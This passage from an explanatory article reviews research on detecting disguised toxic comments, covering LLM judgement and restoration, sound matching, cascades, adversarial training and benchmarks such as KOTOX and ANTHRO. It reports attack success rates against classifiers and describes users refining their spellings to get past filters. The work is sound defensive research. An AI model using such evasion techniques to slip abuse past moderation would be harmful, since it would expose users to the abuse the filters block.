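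To use OCR, a platform would have to draw every comment as an image and then recognise the text in it. It could reduce that work by running OCR only on comments with unusual Unicode characters, but it would then miss disguises made from ordinary keyboard symbols, such as "/\\" for "A".

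## Using large language models to read disguised text

Large language models train on huge amounts of text and can follow a written instruction without further training. A platform can use one against disguised text in three ways:

- Direct judgement: the model decides whether a comment is toxic.
- Restoration: the model rewrites the comment in ordinary spelling, and a smaller classifier scores the result.
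- Data preparation: the model labels comments or writes disguised ones, and a smaller classifier trains on them.

A large model used for data preparation finishes its work before any user posts a comment. The other two uses require the model to run while the service is running, as does ContiGuard, in which a language model writes notes for the classifier.

### One comment, judged and restored

Suppose someone types "you are so dft", meaning "daft". For direct judgement, the software sends the model the comment with an instruction such as "Answer 1 if this text is offensive and 0 if it is not". For restoration, it asks the model to rewrite the comment in standard spelling. The table shows possible outcomes.

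| Outcome | Direct judgement | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | "you are so daft", which the classifier flags |
| Wrong reading | 0, because the model takes "dft" for "deft" | "you are so deft", which the classifier passes |
| Refusal | An apology instead of a number | An apology, which the classifier passes |
| Invented toxicity | 1 for "my dft is done", where "dft" means "draft" | "my daft is done", which the classifier may flag |

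Software can easily detect a refusal in direct judgement because the reply is neither 0 nor 1. In restoration, a refusal looks like any other sentence, so the software has to check that the reply still resembles the original comment. Wrong readings are harder to detect automatically than refusals, but a restored sentence at least shows a moderator how the model read the comment.

Unlike the word correctors described earlier, which choose from a fixed vocabulary, a language model can write any word. This lets it restore a rare insult, but it can also produce words that the writer didn't type.

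### Direct judgement of Chinese homophones and emoji

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested direct judgement on 4,582 Chinese social-media sentences, half of them offensive. Every offensive sentence contains a word from a list of offensive terms. When choosing harmless sentences, they preferred ones that also contain a listed term, so single words are a poor guide to whether a sentence is offensive. They then made two disguised versions of the data, one with homophones and one with emoji, aiming to replace 30% of each sentence.

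The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences. Guessing would score about 0.5. COLDetector is a small BERT classifier trained on the COLD dataset. The researchers fine-tuned the three open language models on the same dataset and used GPT-4o without fine-tuning. All four language models received their instructions in Chinese.

| Model | Undisguised | Homophones | Emoji |
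|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

GPT-4o scored higher than COLDetector by 0.171 on undisguised sentences, 0.145 on homophones and 0.139 on emoji. It did better on disguised text because it was better at judging offensive Chinese in general, not because disguises affected it less. Homophones lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.069 and COLDetector's by only 0.043, although COLDetector's score was already closer to chance and had less room to fall. The test didn't include a small classifier trained on disguised examples, which would be a stronger comparison.

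The language of the instruction also affected the results. On text disguised with emoji, GPT-4o scored 0.754 with a Chinese instruction and 0.621 with an English one. That drop was three times as large as the one emoji caused under the Chinese instruction. On homophones, the English instruction lowered its score by only 0.018, much less than the homophones themselves did.

Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the Pinyin spelling of each sentence, because homophones have the same Pinyin. They report that this made all the models worse, but in their table GPT-4o improved slightly on homophones, from 0.727 to 0.741 with the Chinese instruction. That gain may be noise. When GPT-4o received only Pinyin, which should be the same for the original and the homophone version, its scores on the two versions differed by 0.018, which is more than the gain. On undisguised text, adding Pinyin lowered its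 score by 0.033.

GPT-4o sometimes gave the correct verdict but misinterpreted the sentence. It rightly flagged one disguised insult but explained it as a disrespectful abbreviation for domestic violence, which the sentence did not mention. It classified another, an insult to overweight women, as non-toxic, explaining it as a joke about chocolate eggs with toys inside. The key word in that insult was slang, so restoring the spelling would not have helped.

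Macro F1 combines missed insults and false alarms, and Xiao and colleagues do not report the false alarms separately. That figure matters because efforts to improve detection may increase false alarms. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on eight kinds of disguise and found them less able to detect disguised toxic text. They report that putting a few disguised examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on them could make the models overcorrect and label many normal texts as toxic.

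More recent results suggest that large losses are avoidable. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests BRACE, a detector for harmful chat, on 500 examples. Replacing half of the content words with Pinyin lowered F1 by 0.0014, and replacing 30 or 50% of the text with English lowered it by 0.0043. With homophones or look-alikes, F1 rose by 0.011, which the paper warns against reading as a real benefit. The test does not show which part of BRACE makes it robust. It also uses conversations, where surrounding messages may reveal what a disguised word means.

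### Small classifiers trained on Korean disguises

A small classifier can match a large language model if its training covers the disguises in the test. The evidence comes from KOTOX, a dataset of 6,882 pairs of neutral and toxic Korean sentences introduced in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. A program disguised both sentences of each pair by applying two, three or four of 17 rules.

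The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for three small classifiers. Each cell shows the score on undisguised text, then on disguised text.

| Training text | HateBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 76.7 / 65.9 | 91.9 / 70.0 | 95.1 / 53.7 |
| Disguised | 77.2 / 71.7 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 / 71.3 | 92.7 / 86.9 | 96.2 / 88.1 |

Training on disguised text raised scores on disguised text by 6 to 36 points without lowering scores on undisguised text. XLM-R's gain is the least certain. Its score of 53.7 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 27 points, so a single failed run could account for much of the difference.

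The large model in the comparison was GPT-4.1, with five examples in its prompt. After training on KOTOX, the small classifiers scored close to it and in some cases higher. They had trained on thousands of sentences disguised by the same 17 rules as the test sentences, an advantage they lose when users invent new disguises. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, though the test includes disguised neutral sentences.

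### Restoring Korean text

For restoration, the researchers gave language models the disguised neutral sentences and asked for standard Korean. They scored the results with chrF, which compares short character sequences in the output with those in the correct sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Restorer | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned on KOTOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
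| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | not tested |

Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on 500 of the test sentences, so most of the meaning was still readable despite the disguises. GPT-4.1 did better than the fine-tuned open models but scored almost 30 points below the native speakers. The fine-tuned models scored only 22.0 to 30.6 on 144 disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, a test that did not include GPT-4.1.

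The mistakes would be hard for a moderator to notice. Only 1% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's outputs still contained disguised characters. When the model could not recover a word, it usually wrote fluent Korean with the wrong content. It turned a disguised "seafood" into "beef" and "spicy taste" into "delicious". The same kind of error could replace an insult with a harmless word, or the reverse.

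Inserted symbols and emoji cause the most classification errors, but Qwen removed them almost perfectly. Removing them before classification, perhaps with a simple rule, could therefore help a great deal. Qwen had more trouble with extra vowels inside a syllable and with words translated into another language and spelt out in Korean letters, because the disguised text could have several originals.

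None of these experiments passed the restored text to a toxic-text classifier. The best evidence that restoration raises recall still comes from TextShield, whose translation network is not a large language model.

### Matching by sound, then checking with a language model

One way to stop a language model inventing words is to let it choose only between the word in the comment and a word on a list. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, do this for Chinese homophones, such as "spicy chicken" (là jī) for "rubbish" (lā jī). Their method needs no training and no prompt:

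1. Link characters that have the same Pinyin spelling, ignoring tone. Add links for sounds that some dialects merge, such as "n" and "l".
2. Compile a list of toxic words in their ordinary spelling.
3. Search the comment for any string as long as a listed word whose characters all link to that word's characters.
4. Use a language model to compare the original sentence with a version containing the listed word.
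5. Make the replacement that raises the sentence's probability most, then repeat steps 4 and 5 until no replacement raises it.

If X is the current sentence and X′ the version with a listed word, step 4 calculates

d = log P(X) − log P(X′)

A negative d means that the listed word fits better. "Clean" (gān jìng), for example, matches "troll" (gàng jīng) in step 3. If "the room is clean" has a log probability of −21 and "the room is troll" −33, d is 12 and the sentence stays as it is. If "he is such a clean" has −34 and "he is such a troll" −26, d is −8 and the method replaces the word. (The numbers are invented.)

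Most language models predict each word only from the words before it, but comparing whole sentences also takes the words after it into account. A second version of the method uses BERT, which can predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on the homophone sentences of ToxiCloakCN. In their version of the data, only 2.6% of characters were disguised. The results in the table are measured per character, and the last column shows the share of all characters that were ordinary but wrongly changed. The figures for the two prompted models are calculated from their accuracy and F1.

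| Method | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Wrongly changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound matching alone | 77.8 | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| With BERT as the check | 54.5 | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| With a language model as the check | 64.1 | 90.4 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to correct | 28 | 6 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to correct | 31 | 5 | 16 |

The language model's check removed about 99% of the wrong changes but lowered recall by 14 points. The prompted models restored fewer disguised characters and altered far more ordinary ones. Their totals may include characters that only shifted position because the model added or dropped one earlier in the sentence.

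However, the comparison favours the new method. The program that disguised the sentences drew its keywords from the original dataset's toxic word list, and the method used a cleaned-up copy of that list, which the prompted models did not receive. A platform's list would lack some of the words its users disguise, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot discover new toxic terms. The method also does not cover emoji or characters split into parts.

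The method also worked when links between similar-looking characters replaced the sound links. In 200 sampled sentences, three readers judged that no disguise remained in 89% of the outputs, compared with 77% for the best competing spelling corrector. A newer language model did not improve the results, which suggests that the matching matters more than the model. The method ran faster than asking the same model to write out a corrected sentence, because the model only has to score text. The BERT version was faster still.

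### Preparing data for a smaller classifier

Language models can also supply training data, as they did for KOTOX. Rules produced most of its disguises, but some required translating a Korean word into English or Japanese and spelling the result in Korean letters. The researchers used a language model for these, instructing it to change no more than half of each sentence and to leave unclear words alone.

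People still have to check data generated by language models. KOTOX drew its sentence pairs from an earlier dataset in which a language model had rewritten neutral sentences as toxic ones. Three annotators reviewed all 7,555 pairs and unanimously accepted only 5,160. They rejected pairs whose "neutral" sentence was already toxic, whose "toxic" sentence was not clearly offensive, or whose text made no sense. A classifier trained on the unfiltered data would have learned from those wrong labels.

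### Price, speed and cascades

A platform that uses a large language model to judge comments directly pays for it on every comment, and the gain over cheaper models can be small. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, compared commercial language models with decision models, which also accept criteria in plain language but only choose among given answers. On diagnostic hate-speech cases, the best decision model offered as an online service came within 1.6 points of the best language model's macro F1 at about 97% lower cost. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the language models were significantly better on only one of the study's four datasets. Giving the decision models a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of their answers without consistently improving them. These figures are for hate speech in general, so the gap on disguised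 spelling could be larger.

OpenAI reports similar limits for its open safety classifier, a language model that judges text against a written policy. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that the model takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to use on all of a platform's content.

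A cascade reduces the cost by sending only doubtful comments to the large model. In this invented example, a small classifier passes comments that score below 0.3, flags those above 0.8 and sends the rest to the large model.

| Comment | Small classifier's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| you are so kind | 0.02 | Passes |
| you are so daft | 0.91 | Flagged |
| you are so d4ft | 0.45 | Goes to the language model |
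| you are so dft | 0.08 | Passes |

If the small classifier costs c per comment, the large model costs C, and a share q of comments goes on to the large model, the average cost per comment is

c + q · C

With c at 3% of C and q at 5%, the cascade costs 8% as much as running the large model on everything.

The last row of the table shows this design's weakness on disguised text. A good disguise makes the small classifier confidently wrong, so the comment never reaches the large model, which might have detected the insult. If the small classifier passes 40 of 100 disguised insults as harmless, the cascade can catch at most 60, however good the large model is.

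Reducing the lower threshold sends more disguised insults to the language model but costs more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a cascade of this kind for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model then reviews it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. A platform could also send the model any comment with mixed alphabets or symbols inside words, whatever its score, though this rule would miss spellings such as "dft", which contains neither.

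A cascade can have a human moderator as its last step. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate from a language model's output how reliable its verdict is, and weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. In the simplest case, a comment should go to a person if

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a wrong verdict costs 20 times as much as a review, the software should send for review every verdict with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

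### Roblox's filter and chat rewriting

Roblox, the gaming platform whose users got round its filter with phonetic spellings, now combines all of these uses. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter with three parts. Rules block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes. Specialised models, derived from a larger model and trained on real and simulated messages, handle ordinary traffic. Very large models decide the uncertain cases. Roblox does not run them on every message because they are too slow for live chat and often increase false alarms.

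The company reports that the combination is better at detecting "leet-speak", in which numbers or symbols replace letters, but gives no figure for the improvement. It does report a 20-fold reduction in missed attempts to share or request personal information. It also reports 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties following abuse reports in experiments with warnings and time-outs.

In March 2026, Roblox also began rewriting messages that contain profanity instead of showing a row of hash signs. "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". Roblox notifies everyone in the chat of the change, and the sender still faces the usual penalties. Roblox's claim about leet-speak applies to the filter, not the rewriting, for which the company gives no accuracy figure.

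KOTOX includes a similar task, in which models had to turn disguised toxic sentences into polite ones. About 80% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's outputs remained closer to the toxic original than to the polite reference. The model often corrected the spelling but kept the insult. In a live chat, that mistake would make the insult easier for other users to read.

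## How defences are tested and what they cost on clean text

A defence's score depends partly on the test. Suppose a rule flags every comment containing a word that isn't in the dictionary. It flags 98% of disguised insults, but also 10% of harmless comments, because people make typos and mention unusual names. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 94%. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary comments, 80 might be toxic, with 5 of those disguised. The rule would catch those 5 but wrongly flag 992 harmless comments. It would also miss most of the other 75 insults, because words like "idiot" are in the dictionary.

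Eighty in 10,000 is realistic, since *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) reports that 0.8% of Reddit comments are toxic. At that rate, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.2% accurate. Test sets still commonly leave out ordinary harmless text. Abusager and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, report 96.04% accuracy at sorting tweets into five kinds of hate, after removing the tweets that contained none. That test suits their question, but a platform could not use the result to predict false alarms.

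Some tests also count disguises that nobody can read. Suppose 40 of 100 disguised insults are unreadable, and a defence catches 30 of those and 30 of the 60 readable ones. Its measured recall is 60%, but it catches only half of the insults that could hurt someone.

### ANTHRO and the disguises people write

Most of the experiments described so far used disguises made by a program. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected spellings from real text instead. Their method, ANTHRO, draws on 18.3 million texts from sources such as Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news comments:

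1. Give every word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. Look-alikes such as "0" and "o" count as the same character. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.
2. Store words with the same code together.
3. To find variants of a word, look up its code and keep the entries within a small edit distance.

This produced more than 600,000 variants, but some are typos or emphatic spellings rather than disguises. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that the method even treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other.

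Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three programs that generate disguised spellings. They took variants of five offensive words and counted those that at least 50 Reddit users had written. They also attacked a RoBERTa classifier trained on toxic comments, with and without three normalisers that strip accents, map look-alikes and correct spelling.

| Source of disguises | Variants found on Reddit | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, three normalisers |
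|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (accents) | 3.2% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alikes) | 0% | 52% | 2% |
| TextBugger (simulated typos) | 51.6% | 77% | 68% |
| ANTHRO (human-written) | 82.4% | 84% | 80% |

The normalisers worked best against the disguises that people use least. A test with only VIPER or DeepWordBug would have made the normalisers look like a nearly complete solution. The Reddit counts are small (31 variants each for VIPER and DeepWordBug), and Reddit was one of ANTHRO's own sources. But a larger check on 34 million news comments also ranked ANTHRO first and TextBugger second. It found 55.7% of ANTHRO's variants, 7.1% of TextBugger's, and less than 0.3% of VIPER's and DeepWordBug's.

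Readers also found ANTHRO's texts closer to the original meaning than TextBugger's. For example, TextBugger changed "dumb" to "dub". A classifier that lets "you are dub" through may have missed nothing a reader would recognise as an insult.

Le and colleagues then tested two more defences: a classifier that reads only the sound codes, and a BERT classifier adversarially trained on variants from a separate collection of news comments. The table shows attack success on toxic comments, with an undefended BERT for comparison.

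| Defence | ANTHRO variants | ANTHRO and TextBugger variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 82% |
| Three normalisers | 65% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 41% | 72% |
| Sound codes only | 14% | 86% |

The sound-based classifier scores very well in the first column because ANTHRO picks variants that share a sound code. In the second column, where the attacker could also use variants with a different code, it did no better than an undefended classifier. Adversarial training held up better, though nearly three quarters of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knew how the sound-based defence worked would have tried variants with a different code first, so a defence needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker. Meta's normaliser was tested this way, and it gained only 1.8 points against the red team.

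In a last experiment, Le and colleagues compared the adversarially trained BERT with Perspective on 200 toxic comments. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when random human-written variants replaced a quarter of the words, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. BERT's score stayed fairly level, and the paper reports that it beat Perspective by 3 to 14%. The paper calls these scores precision, but precision is always 1 when every test comment is toxic, so they must be recall. Because the test had no harmless comments, it can't show whether the retrained BERT recognised more disguises or flagged more of everything. With 200 comments, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the low end of BERT's lead could be chance.

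On the same 200 comments, Perspective's recall was 0.82 with random variants but 0.12 when a program searched ANTHRO's and TextBugger's variants for those that lowered the score most. The random variants resemble the work of a user who misspells something once, while the search resembles someone who can see the scores and keeps trying.

### NoisyHate

Ye and colleagues built a test set from ANTHRO's human-written variants. They took toxic comments from Civil Comments and used a BERT classifier to find the word that most affected each comment's score. They replaced that word with a variant and asked five crowd workers to rate the substitution. Of 2,120 altered sentences, 1,707 remained after the researchers removed responses from workers who had not located the altered word, and 1,339 remained after they applied the workers' ratings. The workers rejected more than 30% of the variants with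 missing letters or special characters, two kinds of change that programs make freely.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the disguised ones. BERT came second on disguised comments with 55.7%, though it may have been at a disadvantage because another BERT model had chosen which words to disguise. Perspective flagged the fewest original comments of any model tested, so its lead on disguised comments probably doesn't come from flagging text more readily in general.

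The researchers also ran four spell checkers, which restored between 58 and 76% of the altered words. These figures overstate how well the spell checkers worked, because two of the five types of variant only change capital letters. The researchers converted the output to lower case before checking it, so these words counted as corrected even if the spell checker left them alone. NeuSpell, a neural spell checker, restored 29% of words with repeated letters and 55% of words with missing ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues' network had done much better, recovering 97% of words with an extra letter and 86% of words with a missing one, but a program had made those misspellings. The comparison is rough because the systems also differ.

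Published disguises also lose their value as tests once developers know about them. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four of them to Perspective. One was a sentence from the 2017 demonstration, whose score had fallen from 0.84 to 0.20 when "idiot" became "idiiot". The disguised version now scored 0.88, and none of the four scored below 0.55. The sample is small, but at least for spelling it contradicts the claim in *Not-in-Perspective* that the service had not significantly improved. Perspective still missed a third of the disguised comments in NoisyHate, so it had improved more on known examples than on new ones.

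The spellings are real, but a program inserted them into the comments. All of the comments are also toxic, so neither these results nor ContiGuard's good performance on NoisyHate is evidence about false alarms.

### HateCheck's spelling tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers, sorted into 29 tests that each isolate one ability. Five of the tests alter the spelling of hateful statements, and researchers wrote these cases by hand. The table gives the percentage of cases that Perspective and the more sensitive of two BERT classifiers classified correctly. The first row is calculated from the other 13 tests of hateful text.

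| Test | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, ordinary spelling | 83 | 95 |
| Hateful, letters swapped | 70 | 89 |
| Hateful, letters missing | 59 | 74 |
| Hateful, words joined | 68 | 80 |
| Hateful, spaces between letters | 44 | 74 |
| Hateful, numbers for letters | 48 | 68 |
| Harmless | 36 | 48 |

Across all five spelling tests, Perspective's recall was about 19 points lower than on ordinary spelling, and BERT's was about 27 points lower. BERT scored 31 points lower on Kurita and colleagues' generated disguises, which included distractors. Human-written disguises therefore do not seem to damage an undefended classifier more than generated ones do. They do more damage to a defended classifier, because tools built for generated disguises undo fewer of the human-written ones. TextShield's translation step showed the same pattern in Chinese.

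The harmless cases in HateCheck are deliberately difficult, but all of them use ordinary spelling. A classifier that flagged every odd spelling would get full marks on the five spelling tests and lose none elsewhere for doing so. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result only rules out one weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to other languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin scripts, but its disguised cases are also hateful.

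### When adversarial training pays

Whether a defence improves a platform's recall depends on how much of its toxic text is disguised. If q is that share, overall recall is

R = (1 − q) · R_clean + q · R_disguised

For Kurita and colleagues' BERT classifier, adversarial training lowered recall on clean comments from 0.914 to 0.904 and raised it on disguised comments from 0.604 to 0.765. Overall recall is therefore

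before: 0.914 − 0.310q

after: 0.904 − 0.139q

The two are equal when 0.171q = 0.010, or q = 5.8%, so adversarial training raises overall recall only if more than about 6% of toxic comments are disguised.

This break-even point is sensitive to small changes in the measured loss on clean text. The loss of 0.010 is about 60 of the 6,080 toxic comments in the test set, and it was measured in a single training run. If the loss were 0.020, the break-even point would be 11%, and if there were no loss, the training would be worthwhile at any q.

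Recall leaves out the false alarms, but the F1 scores make it possible to work them out. Solving F1 = 2PR/(P + R) for precision gives

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

On clean comments, BERT's F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653 and its precision from 0.55 to 0.51. The test set has about 64,000 comments, 9.5% of them toxic.

| Clean test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 5,557 | 5,496 |
| Harmless and flagged | 4,588 | 5,258 |
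| Share of harmless comments flagged | 7.9% | 9.1% |

Adversarial training added about 670 false alarms. The number of extra toxic comments it catches depends on q, the share of toxic comments that are disguised. If q were 20%, the retrained classifier would catch about 147 more toxic comments in total. For the extra catches to match the extra false alarms, q would have to be about 70%. A platform that sends flagged comments to moderators might accept the retrained classifier at a lower q, since each false alarm would only take up a moderator's time, but a platform that deletes flagged comments automatically has more reason to reject it.

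The recall formula is not enough because it leaves out false alarms. Adversarial training raised the denoising autoencoder's recall on clean comments too, from 0.894 to 0.912, so judged on recall alone, the training helps at any q. But by the same calculation as before, it also added about 870 false alarms.

The effect on precision also depends on how common toxic text is. The next table shows this effect for different shares of toxic comments, assuming that BERT's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

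| Toxic share | Precision before | Precision after | Extra false alarms per 64,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 370 |
| 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 670 |
| 0.8% (Reddit) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 730 |

The loss of precision from adversarial training is barely visible on a balanced test set. At Reddit's rate of toxic text, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong even before adversarial training, so a platform would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower recall.

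Kurita and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each classifier, so a more lenient threshold may explain part of the extra recall and part of the extra false alarms. If the retrained classifier used a threshold high enough that it flagged only 4,588 harmless comments, its recall would fall on both clean and disguised text, and the break-even point would be above 6%.

### How much toxic text is disguised

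Measured values of q are hard to find. The nearest estimate comes from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 620,045 posts about video games, with a focus on otome games (romance games made mainly for women). The researchers used a language model to find toxic posts, then examined the toxic words and phrases in the otome communities. On the Chinese platform Weibo, 5.03% of the distinct toxic phrases replaced characters with symbols or with characters that sound or look similar, compared with 0.33% on Reddit.

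Both figures are below the break-even point, though Weibo's is only slightly below it. If they were the true values of q, adversarial training would lower BERT's overall recall by about 0.001 on Weibo and 0.009 on Reddit. The Reddit figure is the better match because that BERT classifier was trained on English.

Zhang and colleagues counted each distinct phrase once, however many posts contained it, so neither figure measures q, the share of posts that are disguised. q is lower than the share of disguised phrases if most people type the plain insult and a few invent their own spellings, and higher if one disguised spelling is very popular. The phrases also came only from posts that the language model had classified as toxic, so the count probably misses the best disguises. Abbreviations made up another 6.58% of phrases on Weibo and 5.11% on Reddit. Counting them as disguises would put Weibo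 well above the break-even point, although many are established terms that a classifier can learn from ordinary training data.

A platform's q also changes with its filter, because people have little reason to disguise an insult that nothing blocks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* followed 12,612 messages from 94 users who had already had messages masked by the filter, and describes them as continually refining their spelling and wording in response. An estimate of q from a lightly filtered forum would therefore be too low for a strictly filtered game.

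The Roblox data can't supply a value of q either. The researchers transcribed chat from screen recordings and removed messages more than 85% similar to another, which would delete many second attempts that differ from the first by only a letter or two.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

A small group of writers can face a much higher false-alarm rate than the average. In the calculation above, adversarial training raised the average rate by 1.2 points. If all the extra errors fell on the 5% of harmless comments with the most unusual spelling (an invented share), the rate for those comments would rise by 23 points. The people who wrote them might be learning the language or writing in dialect. Kurita and colleagues did not break down their results by writer, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

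HateCheck provides some evidence on which harmless texts are wrongly flagged, though only for classifiers without any spelling defence. Perspective correctly passed only 28% of harmless cases containing a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. It passed 16% of cases that quote hate to condemn it, and 4% of negated statements, such as saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. One BERT classifier passed only 21% of neutral sentences that mention a group, while another with the same architecture but different training data passed 59%. Röttger and colleagues conclude that errors on reclaimed slurs penalise the communities that hate speech usually targets.

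A spelling defence could make these errors more frequent. Someone who writes "stop calling people id**ts" may have masked the word out of politeness. A normaliser restores it, so the classifier receives a plain insult inside a condemnation, and classifiers often misjudge such sentences.

Some people disguise text for reasons unrelated to abuse. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) traces replacing letters with numbers partly to users who wanted to keep their posts out of keyword searches, and notes that people also do it to get round censorship. Bhalerao and colleagues warned that these users risk more than false alarms. If a platform stores the normalised text, anyone with access can search it for the words the writer meant to hide. Discarding the normalised copy after scoring would reduce that risk.

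Users of other scripts, such as Persian, face the normaliser errors described earlier, which only harmless comments in those languages can reveal.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

An evaluation that avoids these problems would give at least the following figures, each with and without the defence:

- Recall on clean and on disguised toxic comments, with thresholds set so that both versions flag the same share of clean harmless comments.
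- The share of harmless comments flagged at the platform's existing threshold, and the precision that follows from the platform's real share of toxic text.
- The same share for harmless comments with typos, dialect spellings, masked words or other scripts, listed separately.
- Recall for each kind of disguise, including some kinds and some insults that the developers kept out of training.
- Recall on disguises that users wrote themselves, and the share of them that readers could understand.
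- The success rate of an attacker who knows the defence, and the number of attempts needed per comment.
- An estimate of q for the platform, next to the q at which the defence starts to pay.
- The variation between repeated training runs, since differences of 1 or 2 points often decide the comparison.
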